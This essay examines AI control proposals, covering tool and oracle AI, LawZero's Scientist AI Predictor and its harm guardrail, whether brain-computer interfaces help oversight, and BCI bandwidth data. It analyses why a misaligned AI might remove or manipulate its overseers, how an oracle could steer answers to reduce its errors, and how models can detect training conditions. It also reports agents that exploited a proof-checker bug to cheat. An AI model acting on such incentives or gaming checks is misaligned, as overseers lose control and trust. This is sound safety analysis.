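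Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), using Google Maps as his example. An agent and a tool can do the same calculation, finding the action that would maximise some quantity given the data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it with its likely effects and the alternatives, and the user decides. The designers of Google Maps never gave it a goal that tricking a driver would serve.

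The 2012 oracle, by contrast, has a goal and needs confinement in case the goal is wrong. Tools also do not have to answer questions, since a spreadsheet or a search engine would qualify. The essayist Gwern Branwen objected that people will want to turn tools into agents.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, moved further from the idea of a single wise machine. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Together the services could do everything a superintelligence could, including the research needed to create new services, without any one system pursuing broad, long-term aims. Unlike an oracle, a service may act, for example by driving a lorry or running a laboratory. The safety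 of Drexler's proposal depends on keeping each task narrow, and it might be lost if someone connected enough services to a planner.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is closest to a predictor. LawZero's *Research* page describes agency as depending on intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goal-directedness, each of which comes in degrees. The 2012 oracle keeps the intelligence but limits the means to affect the world. Scientist AI is meant to lack goals as well, so that it has no reason to escape its confinement.

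*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) first described the design. One part generated theories to explain data, another used those theories to answer questions, and both kept track of their uncertainty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) gives a more detailed version built around the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true.

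They object to how language models are trained. The models learn to continue text written by people, some of whom lie, flatter or fear death, so the models may pick up the same tendencies. Developers then train the models to please evaluators, which rewards the models for their effect on people. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast *80,000 Hours* in 2026, says that a model may therefore represent the truth internally but answer questions as some persona would. Bengio proposes training for honesty from the start, and told the podcast that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

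### One medical claim, from press release to answer

Suppose a company announces that its supplement prevents migraines. A language model trained on this sentence learns to produce it. The Scientist AI pipeline instead starts by rewriting it as a statement that is true whether or not the supplement works: "In March 2025 the company stated that its supplement prevents migraines."

Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualization. It marks each record in the training data as either a factual observation or a communication act, meaning that a named source said something at a certain time and place. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as factual observations, and everything else is a communication act by default. A journal article's conclusion that the supplement works is therefore a communication act. In the paper's example, a Flat Earth Society page claims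 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The data would record that the society said so in 2025, and the claim itself would be a hypothesis with a negligible probability.

The next step is to estimate whether the company's claim is true. The Predictor is a neural network, and training pushes its answers towards those of an ideal reasoner who starts with broad prior beliefs $P_0$ and updates them on the whole dataset $D_n$. For a statement $y$ in a context $x$, the target is

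$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Suppose one in ten supplements of this kind works. The company would announce success with probability 0.9 if its supplement works and 0.6 if it does not, because companies prefer to report good news. The announcement is 1.5 times as likely if the supplement works, so it raises the odds that the supplement works from 1:9 to 1:6, and the probability from 10% to about 14%. A hundred websites that copy the announcement would barely change this probability, since they would have copied it whether or not the supplement works. But a model that imitates the websites would learn to output the claim that the supplement works. If a clinical trial then gives a result that is 16 times as likely if the supplement works, the odds rise to 16:6 and the probability to about 73%.

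The records contain no direct statement of whether the supplement works, so the Predictor needs some way to learn about facts that nobody has observed. The Explainer provides this by proposing hidden statements that might account for the data. It must include a statement that the claim is true for every claim a source makes. For the supplement, it might add that the company announces success whatever its studies find, or that the patients knew which pill they were taking. The Predictor estimates how probable these statements are. Training favours estimates that explain the records well, which gives the Predictor practice at assessing what is true as well as what people say.

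The Explainer also helps at the time of the question. The network's quick first guess might be 90%. The Explainer then raises the question of whether the patients in the trial knew which pill they had. The Predictor thinks there is an 80% chance that they did not, in which case the supplement works with probability 85%. If they did know, the probability is only 25%. The improved answer is

$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.73$$

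A real system would average over many sets of hidden statements. It could also show the statements with the answer, so a doctor could see that this answer depends heavily on how the trial was run.

Finally, ordinary program code around the Predictor, which the paper calls the scaffold, decides whether to release the answer. It asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out, $h_1$, and how likely it is if the system stays silent, $h_0$. The system withholds the answer if

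$$\log\frac{h_1}{1-h_1} - \log\frac{h_0}{1-h_0} > \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that people have set. Perhaps some patients will stop taking a medicine that works when they read about the supplement, which raises the chance of a given serious harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1.2 in 10,000. The left-hand side is then about 0.18 (using natural logarithms). With a threshold of 0.69, which allows the odds of harm to double, the doctor gets the answer. A question about making a nerve agent might raise the chance of an attack from one in a million to one in a thousand. That gives about 6.9, and the system returns no prediction.

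Throughout training, a Predictor must never be rewarded or selected for what happens after people use its answers. If sales of the supplement collapse, that can be an ordinary record in a later version's training data, but the current version gets no reward or penalty for it. Bengio and colleagues hope this keeps goals from forming, and under certain assumptions they prove a bound on the chance of a dangerous Predictor.

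### Honest answers can still be wrong

Honesty here means only that the Predictor reports what its data and prior beliefs support, whatever effect the answer will have. Its answer could still be far too high if the company ran three other trials that failed and never published them. A good Predictor might allow for this, since its data would contain plenty of evidence that disappointing trials often go unpublished, but its data would not include these three.

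Widely shared mistakes are harder to deal with. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until researchers found that a bacterium causes most of them. We would expect to find a thousand articles blaming stress if stress caused ulcers, but also if doctors had learned the idea from one another. Bengio and colleagues assume that with enough data, facts about the world will usually explain what people say better than other people's statements do, because one fact can account for many statements in many contexts. They say that builders of a real system should test this assumption, which is plausible where measurements are common but most doubtful in fields with many opinions and few measurements.

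The paper also proves that, with enough training, confident errors become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask. An example of such an error is the Predictor giving a probability of 96% where the ideal reasoner would give 85%. The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that the Predictor's answers converge on the ideal reasoner's. The hard part is determining whether they would in practice, and how much computing power that would take.

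The proposal specifies what contextualization has to achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm. The migraine trial shows why one could be hard to write. The trial's basic data are diary entries in which patients describe their headaches. Treating the entries as measurements means trusting the patients, but treating them as communication acts leaves the Predictor with few facts about pain.

The old problem of accuracy also remains in a milder form. "Prevents migraines" could mean that the supplement stops all migraines or makes them slightly rarer in some people. The Predictor is meant to treat such ambiguity as uncertainty, which is better than confidently answering the wrong question. But a doctor who reads "50%" can't tell from the number alone whether the evidence is weak or the question was vague.

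### What people would use it for

In research, the Explainer could suggest hypotheses and the Predictor could estimate how well the evidence supports each one. Scientists could also ask what would happen in experiments they have not run, such as giving the supplement to a thousand people chosen at random. They would still run the important experiments, so a bad prediction would usually waste only time and money.

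Forecasting works the same way. A city could ask how likely its river is to flood next spring, with and without a barrier. The Predictor would compare the outcomes without preferring either. Wiblin likens it to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. Forecasts that people react to are more complicated, because the reaction can change the outcome.

The third use is as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the predicted risk of harm is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes a step, such as installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the consequences, for instance the chance that the patch opens a security hole. The paper recommends adding other, partly independent checks, so that an error in the Predictor does not by itself determine whether an action goes ahead.

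This is probably the most useful of the three where AI agents are already common, but it gives up part of the original case for oracles. The hospital manager was safe because she read the plan before anything happened. An agent that proposes ten thousand actions a day needs an automatic check, so no person reads most of the answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system containing an agent and a guardrail may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. Their safety argument covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not its ordinary errors or the safety of agents built around it.

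Unintentional mistakes by the guardrail would matter a great deal at that scale. Suppose ten of the ten thousand daily actions are harmful, and the guardrail catches 99% of harmful actions but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Each day it would stop about ten harmful actions and a hundred harmless ones, and about every ten days it would let a harmful action through. Because ten out of eleven blocks would be false alarms, the people who run the agent would be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking.

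### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest risks. Most of what LawZero has published about that solution is theory. In July it announced the 2026 paper in a press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which calls the work a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI. The paper claims less, describing its main arguments as semi-formal.

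LawZero's listed research does not include a trained Predictor, but it does include experiments on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, either by masking some values or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Given a few examples, they also learned to distinguish masking from noise. Developers use similar masking in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently. These results are useful for testing AI systems, but they are not evidence that a Predictor would work.

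Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor could use the same architectures, data and computing power as a language model and, in principle, predict text just as well, although they have not tested this. They do not want to build the final Predictor from an existing language model, because the safety argument requires training only on contextualized data. Retraining a language model with their method could still provide early evidence about accuracy and safety.

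Wiblin notes that training a large Predictor from scratch would be expensive, and LawZero now has more money for it. LawZero (2026) announced that in September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to 300 million Canadian dollars. BetaKit (2026) reported that the money will help pay for dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant, and Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' agents.

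## The case that neither technology changes the control problem

Sceptics argue that under both proposals, safety still depends on aligning the AI's goals with what people intend, which is the hard part of the control problem. If the goals match, joining the AI to a brain or restricting it to answering questions adds little safety, because it would have behaved well anyway. If they don't match, the person in the arrangement is an obstacle, and a capable AI has reason to remove or influence that person.

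### The argument in one line

Let $A$ be all the plans open to an agent, let $A_h$ be the plans that a person would let through, and let $U(a)$ be how well plan $a$ serves the agent's goal. Since $A_h$ is part of $A$,

$$\max_{a \in A} U(a) \ge \max_{a \in A_h} U(a)$$

If the person would allow the agent's best plan, the agent does equally well with or without them. If the person would block it, the agent usually does better without them. Suppose an agent is trying to shorten a hospital's waiting list. If its best plan is to see patients sooner, the manager would approve, with or without an implant. If its best plan is to remove everyone who misses a phone call, an implant that helps her block the plan is an obstacle to the agent's goal.

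Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to BCIs in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023). He argued that an advanced AI that is trying to help will understand very well what people tell it in ordinary speech, so it doesn't need a link to their brains. He also argued that people should not let an AI they distrust read from and write to their brains. He had earlier called it dubious to try to create aligned AI through BCIs, because the plan already requires an aligned AI to link with.

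### Applied to merging

niplav concludes that a merge helps only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximiser, meaning a system that always looks for the plan with the highest score. A different kind of system might accept any plan that gets the waiting list below 200 names. If the manager allows one such plan, the system gains nothing by getting rid of her. But niplav adds that how to specify such a system exactly is still an open problem.

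niplav also doubts that a merge would give people any new means of control. Someone at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback or inspect its neural network, and a BCI would mainly make this faster. If the device also writes to the brain, it gives a misaligned AI a new way to influence its overseer.

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that a hybrid of the two would barely differ from a pure AI (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*). Kurzweil made the same argument even though he supports connecting brains to computers. He thought these connections would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

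To illustrate de Garis's point, suppose the brain and the machine start with equal power and the machine's power grows tenfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for effective computing power. The brain would supply 9% of their combined power after one year and 0.1% after three.

However, the brain could stay in control of a merged system while doing only a small share of the processing. A ship's captain supplies almost none of the power that moves the ship, but stays in charge because the crew and engines respond to orders. A merged AI would have to respond to the brain in the same way, so this answer to de Garis assumes that the AI is aligned.

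Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that much depends on how engineers extend the brain. If the added part works on the same basic principles as the brain and integrates with it gradually, the person might stay roughly human and keep their values. Programs very unlike a brain could change how the original brain works, and even smaller differences might produce values that ordinary people don't share. The products companies are now developing connect people to language models, which are much less reassuring than an extension built like a brain.

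Bostrom's doubts in *Superintelligence* were more practical. He thought it unlikely that many people would soon use BCIs as enhancements, because implants can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, reports that he thought BCIs were unlikely to produce superintelligence, partly because of these health risks. niplav points out that critics cite the chapter against BCIs as a safety measure, although it doesn't discuss whether the resulting systems would be aligned. A device that needs no surgery would remove the medical objection, but the person using it could still be an obstacle to a misaligned AI.

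### Applied to oracles

Karnofsky addressed his 2012 essay on tool AI to the Singularity Institute, a research organisation co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied the same year. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that finds the action with the best predicted result and reports it. Yudkowsky objected that the sketch left all the difficult steps unexplained. Such a program must understand what the user wants, model the world, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan. An AI that acts needs almost all of these abilities, so the builders of a tool would face most of the same problems.

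Finding a plan is harder than it sounds. Researchers needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A tool that plans better than people would have to invent such methods itself, so its recommendations would depend on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for.

Explaining recommendations to users is also a problem. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. If the builders require plans that users understand, the system is again choosing its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient ends their own life, which meets the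 request by eliminating the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might turn out to be the right design, but denied that this was obvious. Language models have since weakened part of his case, because they can understand most requests and explain themselves in plain English without anyone having defined either skill mathematically. His main worry still applies, because developers cannot easily tell what training has led a model to aim for when it chooses an answer.

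Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligent system without goals is possible in theory. But they argue more generally that a question-answering model in a persistent world, where today's answers affect tomorrow's questions, is an agent whose actions are text. It can do less with each action than an agent that controls machines, but even if its only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to get users to ask easier questions.

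Suppose a hospital asks an oracle every week how many patients will arrive, and the number has a standard deviation of 20. If the oracle can do no better than predict the average, its mean squared error is $20^2 = 400$. If one of its answers leads managers to cap admissions and the standard deviation falls to 5, the error falls to $5^2 = 25$. An oracle that chooses answers to minimise its errors over the whole year would favour that answer, even if capping admissions is bad for patients.

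This doesn't make every oracle an agent. A barometer affects the world when people read it and stay indoors, but its reading doesn't depend on what they will do. The argument applies to a system that selects answers for their later effects. Bengio and colleagues hope to prevent such selection by never rewarding the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) mention a related objection in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. People want an oracle to give more help to someone defending a computer network than to someone attacking it. An oracle that does this already reflects human values to some extent, so its builders must have partly solved alignment.

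### Is alignment all or nothing?

A similar argument would imply that auditing bookkeepers is pointless, since honest ones don't need it and dishonest ones will hide what they have done. But audits catch thieves, because many make mistakes, and employers use audits because they can't tell in advance who is honest.

Developers are in the same position with AI. Let $a$ be the probability that a system is aligned and $d$ the probability that a misaligned system causes a disaster despite the safeguards. If aligned systems cause none, the risk is

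$$(1-a)\,d$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $d = 0.5$, the risk is 5%. A safeguard that halves $d$ cuts the risk to 2.5%, as would raising $a$ to 0.95. To conclude that safeguards add almost nothing, sceptics have to show that they barely reduce $d$, and the size of that reduction depends on how capable the AI is.

Misalignment also comes in degrees. Suppose an agent that leaves people in charge achieves a share $h$ of the best result it could reach by its own standards. If it tries to remove them, it achieves the whole result with probability $s$ and otherwise gets caught and achieves nothing. An agent that maximises its expected result will try only if

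$$s > h$$

An agent whose goals are close to what people intend might have $h = 0.95$, so it would need to be more than 95% sure of success before an attempt was worthwhile. If its goals were very different, $h$ might be 0.1, and any chance above 10% would be enough. Better alignment raises $h$, while a human veto or a text-only channel can lower $s$. Raising $h$ and lowering $s$ each make the other more useful, until the AI is so capable that $s$ is close to 1 whatever people do. The sceptics are right at that point, because even slight misalignment is then dangerous.

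Below that point, a partly aligned system may be safe in a narrow role. The disputed premise is that a misaligned AI always has enough reason to act against its overseers. An oracle that only answers questions about molecules would have fewer opportunities to act against them than one that advises a government.

Today's AI systems show mixed behaviour. The ten models that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested took shortcuts in about 5% of runs. Genewein and colleagues describe another 2026 experiment, in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. But several agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers thought people could have contained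 the cheating if these agents had been able to reach them or punish the cheats. This is encouraging for oversight of systems that people can still catch, but it can't show what would happen with a superintelligence.

### Solving alignment and buying time

Supporters of oracles can also accept that everything depends on alignment and suggest using an oracle to work on it, for example by having it propose training methods or look for weaknesses in safety tests. On this view, a restricted system could be useful before developers have solved alignment. Some sceptics answer that solving alignment requires so much original thought that any system able to do it would itself be dangerous.

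That objection is weaker where answers are easy to check. If an oracle reports a flaw in a safety test, researchers can reproduce it, but they may have to trust the oracle's claim that a new model is safe. A misaligned oracle could reveal nine flaws and conceal a tenth, so its help could improve the test without showing that the test was good enough.

Enhanced researchers could work on alignment too, and an implant that improved their memory or reasoning need not involve a powerful AI, so the two-branch argument doesn't apply to that kind of enhancement. Shulman thought it could help if many people had it before human-level AI arrived, but he doubted on practical grounds that the available methods would achieve much in time. Large gains would be difficult in adults because much of the variation in cognitive ability arises during early brain development.

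A third reply is that a safeguard that would fail against a superintelligence can still be useful, because it can give people more time. Sotala and Yampolskiy count merging with machines and oracle AI among the most promising proposals for the medium term. For the long term, they put more hope in AI systems that learn human values or have human-like architectures.

Estimates of how much time people might gain differ widely. Kurzweil's couple of decades would be enough to train a new generation of researchers. Shulman expected enhancement to let people keep up for a few weeks or months at most, because AI research would rapidly improve AI while human brains stayed much the same. He therefore thought most of enhancement's value would have to come from better early decisions, such as successfully aligning the first human-level systems. He also suggested that BCIs might let American and Chinese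 leaders verify each other's honesty about an AI treaty. That is highly speculative, but an effective treaty might provide more time than faster overseers could.

### Opportunity cost and equal access

Even if BCIs could be a useful safeguard, niplav doubts that they are a more promising use of researchers' time than interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. niplav proposes interpretability as a benchmark that new approaches should beat, much as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, serves as a benchmark for other charities. Collecting the arguments on both sides raised niplav's estimate of the value of BCI research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, but did not change this view.

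How much Merge Labs and LawZero take away from other safety research depends on where their money and staff would otherwise have gone. Much of the money invested in Merge Labs would probably not have gone to interpretability, so the loss to safety research may be small. LawZero's funding and staff could more plausibly have gone to other work on AI safety.

Another objection is that a tool for safety researchers also helps the people who make AI more capable. Suppose safety researchers need 12 years to solve alignment, while other researchers need 8 to build a dangerous AI. A BCI that doubles everyone's speed cuts these times to 6 and 4 years, so the solution still comes too late. If only the safety researchers have the BCI, they finish in 6 years, 2 years before the dangerous AI. niplav sees no guarantee that they would get such access, though a BCI company with a strong lead could give it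 to them.

Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* reports an argument by the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so make it easier for malicious people to build weapons of mass destruction. If one such person can do more damage than many well-meaning people can prevent, equal access to enhancement makes things worse. niplav distinguishes intelligence from wisdom and expects BCIs that increase only intelligence to have no net effect on safety. Such BCIs might still help if greater intelligence made researchers more likely to recognise the risks of their own work.

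Oracles have the same problem when they answer everyone's questions. Mattsson and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two players, one of them the defender, each search one of two places for a treasure. If exactly one player picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise they share it equally. Without advice, each gets half on average. If an oracle tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender's average rises to three quarters. If it tells both players, the defender's average falls back to a half.

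Their main theorem covers almost all two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, suppose a guard can protect either a vault worth 3 or an office worth 1, and a thief can rob either. If the thief robs the vault with probability $q$, the guard expects to lose $1-q$ by guarding the vault and $3q$ by guarding the office. The thief does best when these are equal, so $q = 1/4$. In a very large contest, neither side may be able to find its best strategy without help. But once an oracle publishes the guard's best strategy, the thief can find his own by solving equations like this one. An oracle therefore can't always help the guard publicly without also helping the thief.

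The public advice may still be worth having. A guard who protects the vault three nights in four limits the average loss to 0.75, whatever the thief does. The theorem also assumes that the oracle can't tell the two sides apart, but companies already limit some of their strongest models to approved users at first. In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, an oracle helps the defender by publishing only some of what it knows. An oracle's operators could similarly let it answer questions about safety tests but not about making AI more capable, although many results would help with both.

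Equal access to BCIs would not necessarily speed up safety and capabilities research equally. Making AI more capable requires large training runs, which a BCI would not make faster. Safety research would gain more if it depends more on careful thought, but this may not hold for safety research that also needs large experiments.

The sceptics' case against BCIs depends on how fast the link can carry information and on whether a faster person can control a machine that keeps improving. Their case against oracles depends on whether a predictor can be accurate without having goals, whether it can inform people without steering them, and whether people would use it instead of agents.

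## How much information can pass between a brain and a computer

Musk's argument for a merge assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type. If so, a device that reads the brain directly should let them communicate much faster. Implants now match the hand at one task, moving a cursor, and reach about half the speed of natural speech. How much faster they can get depends on whether the body or the brain limits the speed of communication.

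### The best results so far

In October 2026 Neuralink announced a cursor-control record of 11.32 bits per second. Its previous best was 10.39, according to Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*. Six participants set personal records, and three beat the previous best. The score depends on how quickly and accurately a person selects targets, not on how fast the cursor moves. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, cautions that nobody has independently checked the record and that laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting.

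Later that month Neuralink published its first speech figures. The participant has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the muscles. When the participant tries to speak, a decoder turns the brain activity into words. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reported that in the first week the decoder produced 75 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with 5.8% wrong. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people and has not yet published a paper. 江's *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether 75 was a peak or an average, or whether the participant knew the sentences in advance.

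University teams had reached similar speeds three years earlier. 江 gives 62 words a minute for a Stanford participant and 78 for one at the University of California, San Francisco, both in 2023. The Stanford decoder got 23.8% of words wrong on a vocabulary of the same size. Progress since then seems to have been in accuracy rather than speed, though differences in patients and tests limit the comparison.

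The best evidence that such a device is useful in daily life comes from a University of California, Davis study in which a person with ALS used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that the patient could work full time and did not need researchers to run the system. These results appeared in *Nature Medicine*, but they too come from one person.

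In September, Paradromics announced the first real-time speech through its own implant. The participant, a woman in her 60s with a motor neuron disease, answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. Paradromics (2026) also found distinct patterns of brain activity for her attempted and imagined speech. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that Neuralink has produced audible words from imagined speech, although peer-reviewed data are still to come. Imagined speech matters for healthy users because they would otherwise have to make the movements of talking to use a device meant to replace it.

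Implants that decode typing are slower. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes one that uses attempted finger movements to infer which keys a person is trying to press. The faster of its two users, who had a spinal cord injury, typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong.

Everyone in these implant trials is a patient. For someone who can't speak or move, 22 words a minute may be a huge improvement. A healthy person would compare the same device with speaking, at about 160 words a minute, or with typing.

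Volunteers who can use their hands have taken part in research that doesn't require surgery. Meta trained a decoder to identify what nine people were typing from magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of their brains' magnetic fields. Each person typed for ten hours, and together they produced about 22,000 sentences. This method may eventually help patients who don't want an operation, but the study can't show that a brain signal is faster than a keyboard, because the volunteers were using one.

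### Converting words into bits

Comparing speech with a cursor requires a common unit, and for that one has to know how much information a word carries. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess a text one letter at a time. From how often they guessed correctly, he estimated that printed English carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At 1 bit per character, and with the typist's convention of five characters to a word, a speed of $w$ words a minute gives

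$$R = \frac{w \times 5 \times 1}{60} \text{ bits per second}$$

For Neuralink's speech participant, $w = 75$ and $R = 6.25$. Shannon's range would put it anywhere from 3.8 to 8.1.

Mistakes lower the rate a little. Shannon's general definition, which *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* sets out, subtracts whatever the receiver still doesn't know:

$$R = \frac{U(X) - U(X|Y)}{t}$$

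Here $U(X)$ is the reader's uncertainty about a word before it arrives, $U(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains after the decoder displays its guess, and $t$ is the time per word. $U(X)$ is 5 bits, and at 75 words a minute, $t$ is 0.8 seconds. The reader doesn't know which 5.8% of the words are wrong, which leaves about 0.32 bits of uncertainty per word. If a wrong word gives no clue to the right one, another $0.058 \times 5$, or 0.29, bits remain. The rate is then $(5 - 0.61)/0.8$, or about 5.5 bits per second.

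The same conversion works for the other ways of producing language. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) cites Neuralink's figure of 8 to 10 bits per second for people without disabilities using a mouse.

| Way of communicating | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant, faster user | 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Ordinary typing | 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Neuralink's speech participant | 75 words a minute | 6.3 (5.5 after errors) |
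| Very fast typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 words a minute | 13.3 |
| Mouse, person without disabilities | | 8 to 10 |
| Neuralink's cursor record | | 11.32 |

The cursor record looks like almost double the speech result, but the two kinds of bit are not equally useful. In a cursor test the computer picks each target at random, so nobody can guess it and every selection counts in full. The usual score for a grid of $N$ squares is

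$$B = \log_2(N-1) \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}{t}$$

where $t$ is now the length of the test. On a grid of 900 squares, each selection is worth 9.8 bits, so a score of 11.32 takes about 69 correct selections a minute. Someone who picked letters from an on-screen keyboard at that pace would write only 14 words a minute, or 1.2 bits per second of English. Larger keys would be easier to hit, and software that completes words would help, but a patient who wants to say something is still much better off with the speech implant.

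Cursor control has improved steadily. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that the best of three patients in a 2017 Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second. If the tests were comparable, growth from 3.7 to 11.32 in nine years would be about 13% a year. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk predicted in 2024 that the rate would reach 100 bits per second and then 1,000, and said that it might reach a megabit in five years. At 13% a year, reaching a megabit per second would take about another 90 years.

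### Do people think at ten bits per second?

A typist at 120 words a minute and a good mouse user both produce about 10 bits per second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed a wide range of human activities and found that nearly all of them run at about this rate.

Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measure counts only what changes the outcome of a task. In typing, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. The rate is the amount of uncertainty about the outcome that a person removes each second.

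The method also works for tasks that involve little hand movement, such as memorising a Rubik's Cube. Some people can solve one blindfolded after studying it for a few seconds. A cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ possible positions, so identifying one takes $\log_2(4.3 \times 10^{19})$, or about 65 bits. Someone who memorises the position in six seconds therefore takes in about 11 bits per second.

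The senses collect vastly more. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* summarises how Zheng and Meister get their figure for vision. Each cone, the type of cell in the eye that detects colour, can pass on about 270 bits per second. One eye has about 6 million cones, so together they carry

$$270 \times 6{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits per second}$$

That is more than a hundred million times what a copy typist gets out of the page through the keyboard.

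The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the larger number measures capacity while the smaller one measures information a person has used. When someone looks at a clear sky, millions of cones send almost the same signal, so a short description would capture most of it. But even if compression removed 99.9% of the visual signal, the rest would still be more than 100,000 times the typist's rate.

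Other neuroscientists have objected that the smaller number leaves out the body. A waiter carrying a full tray through a crowded room continuously adjusts dozens of muscles, but hardly any of this counts if the task is defined as delivering drinks to a table. Jiang accepts that this control is complex but argues that the spinal cord, practised movements and the shape of the body handle most of it, so the brain has to keep choosing only a few things, such as which way to turn. This dispute matters little for the control problem, because balance and muscle control don't help a person check an AI's code.

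More generally, bits may be a poor measure of thought. *Information Theory and Cognition* notes that information theory deals with whole sets of possible messages, while cognition usually concerns one particular message. A reviewer who thinks for an hour and then answers "no" has sent at most one bit, or about 0.0003 bits per second, and that rate doesn't measure how hard or how well she thought. The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore best read as a limit on how fast people turn thinking into choices, not as a measure of everything the brain computes.

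The most important objection for BCIs is that nearly all the evidence comes from people who were using their bodies. Jiang points out that the brain might therefore contain a faster stream of plans or meanings, which a BCI might tap. How fast such a stream might be is unknown. People take several seconds to memorise a Rubik's cube, which is some evidence against a faster stream because slow fingers can't explain the delay, but the delay might only reflect a limit on memory.

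Experiments on choice suggest that some of the delay is internal. By Hick's law, which *Artificial Stupidity* describes, the time people need to make a choice rises in a straight line with the information in it. For a choice that carries $H$ bits,

$$T = a + bH$$

where $a$ covers the time to see the signal and move, and $b$ is the extra time per bit. A BCI could shrink $a$, since no finger has to move. But as long as $b$ stays the same, the rate $H/T$ can't exceed $1/b$ however good the device is. If each bit adds 0.15 seconds, the ceiling is 6.7 bits per second. Practice can make $b$ smaller, so the ceiling isn't fixed for every task.

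*Artificial Stupidity* also lists bottlenecks in attention and action. After noticing one item, people often miss another that follows within about half a second. When they have to respond to two signals in quick succession, the response to the second waits for the first. A faster link would not obviously remove either limit.

### How much a faster link would save

Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes studying a change that an AI agent wants to make to some software, and then types a 30-word objection at 40 words a minute. The typing takes 45 seconds. If a BCI made it instantaneous, the job would take 300 seconds instead of 345, and she could review 15% more changes in a day. In general, if output takes up a share $f$ of the time and the link becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

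$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

With $f = 0.13$, this factor never exceeds 1.15. A faster link would help a great deal with dictating a letter already finished in one's head, because $f$ is then close to 1. Overseeing an AI is much more like the first job than like dictating that letter.

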